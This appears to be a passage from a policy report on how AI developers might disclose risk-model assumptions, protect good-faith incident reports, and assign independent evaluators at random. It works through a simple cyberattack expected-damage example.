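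Outsiders can't check a company's conclusion from the structure of its risk model alone. Suppose a model assumes 1,000 attempted cyberattacks a year, a 10% chance that AI gives an attacker useful help, a 1% chance that a helped attack succeeds, and $50 million in damage from each success. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If a helped attack really has a 5% chance of success, the expected damage is $250 million. An outsider who knows only the model's steps could notice if one was missing, but couldn't tell that the 1% estimate was too low.

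The company could publish how much the answer changes when it varies each number, without publishing the numbers. Readers would learn that the answer depends heavily on the chance of success, and could ask whether a trusted reviewer had checked that number. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for testing risk models, and warn that small changes in poorly supported assumptions can greatly change the results.

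Participants also said that companies might not share such information at all, because revealing a danger before fixing it could lead to lawsuits or damage their reputation. They suggested legal protection for reports made in good faith. That protection should cover the act of reporting but not the negligence that caused the problem, or companies could escape responsibility by confessing. They also wanted an independent body to collect reports, and cited the aviation safety reporting system, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

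Participants thought that an organisation shouldn't advise a developer and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a research topic. Random assignment could ease the conflict METR described at OpenAI, because a company couldn't avoid a tough reviewer by inviting a gentler one next time. It would work only if the company had to accept the reviewer it was assigned.
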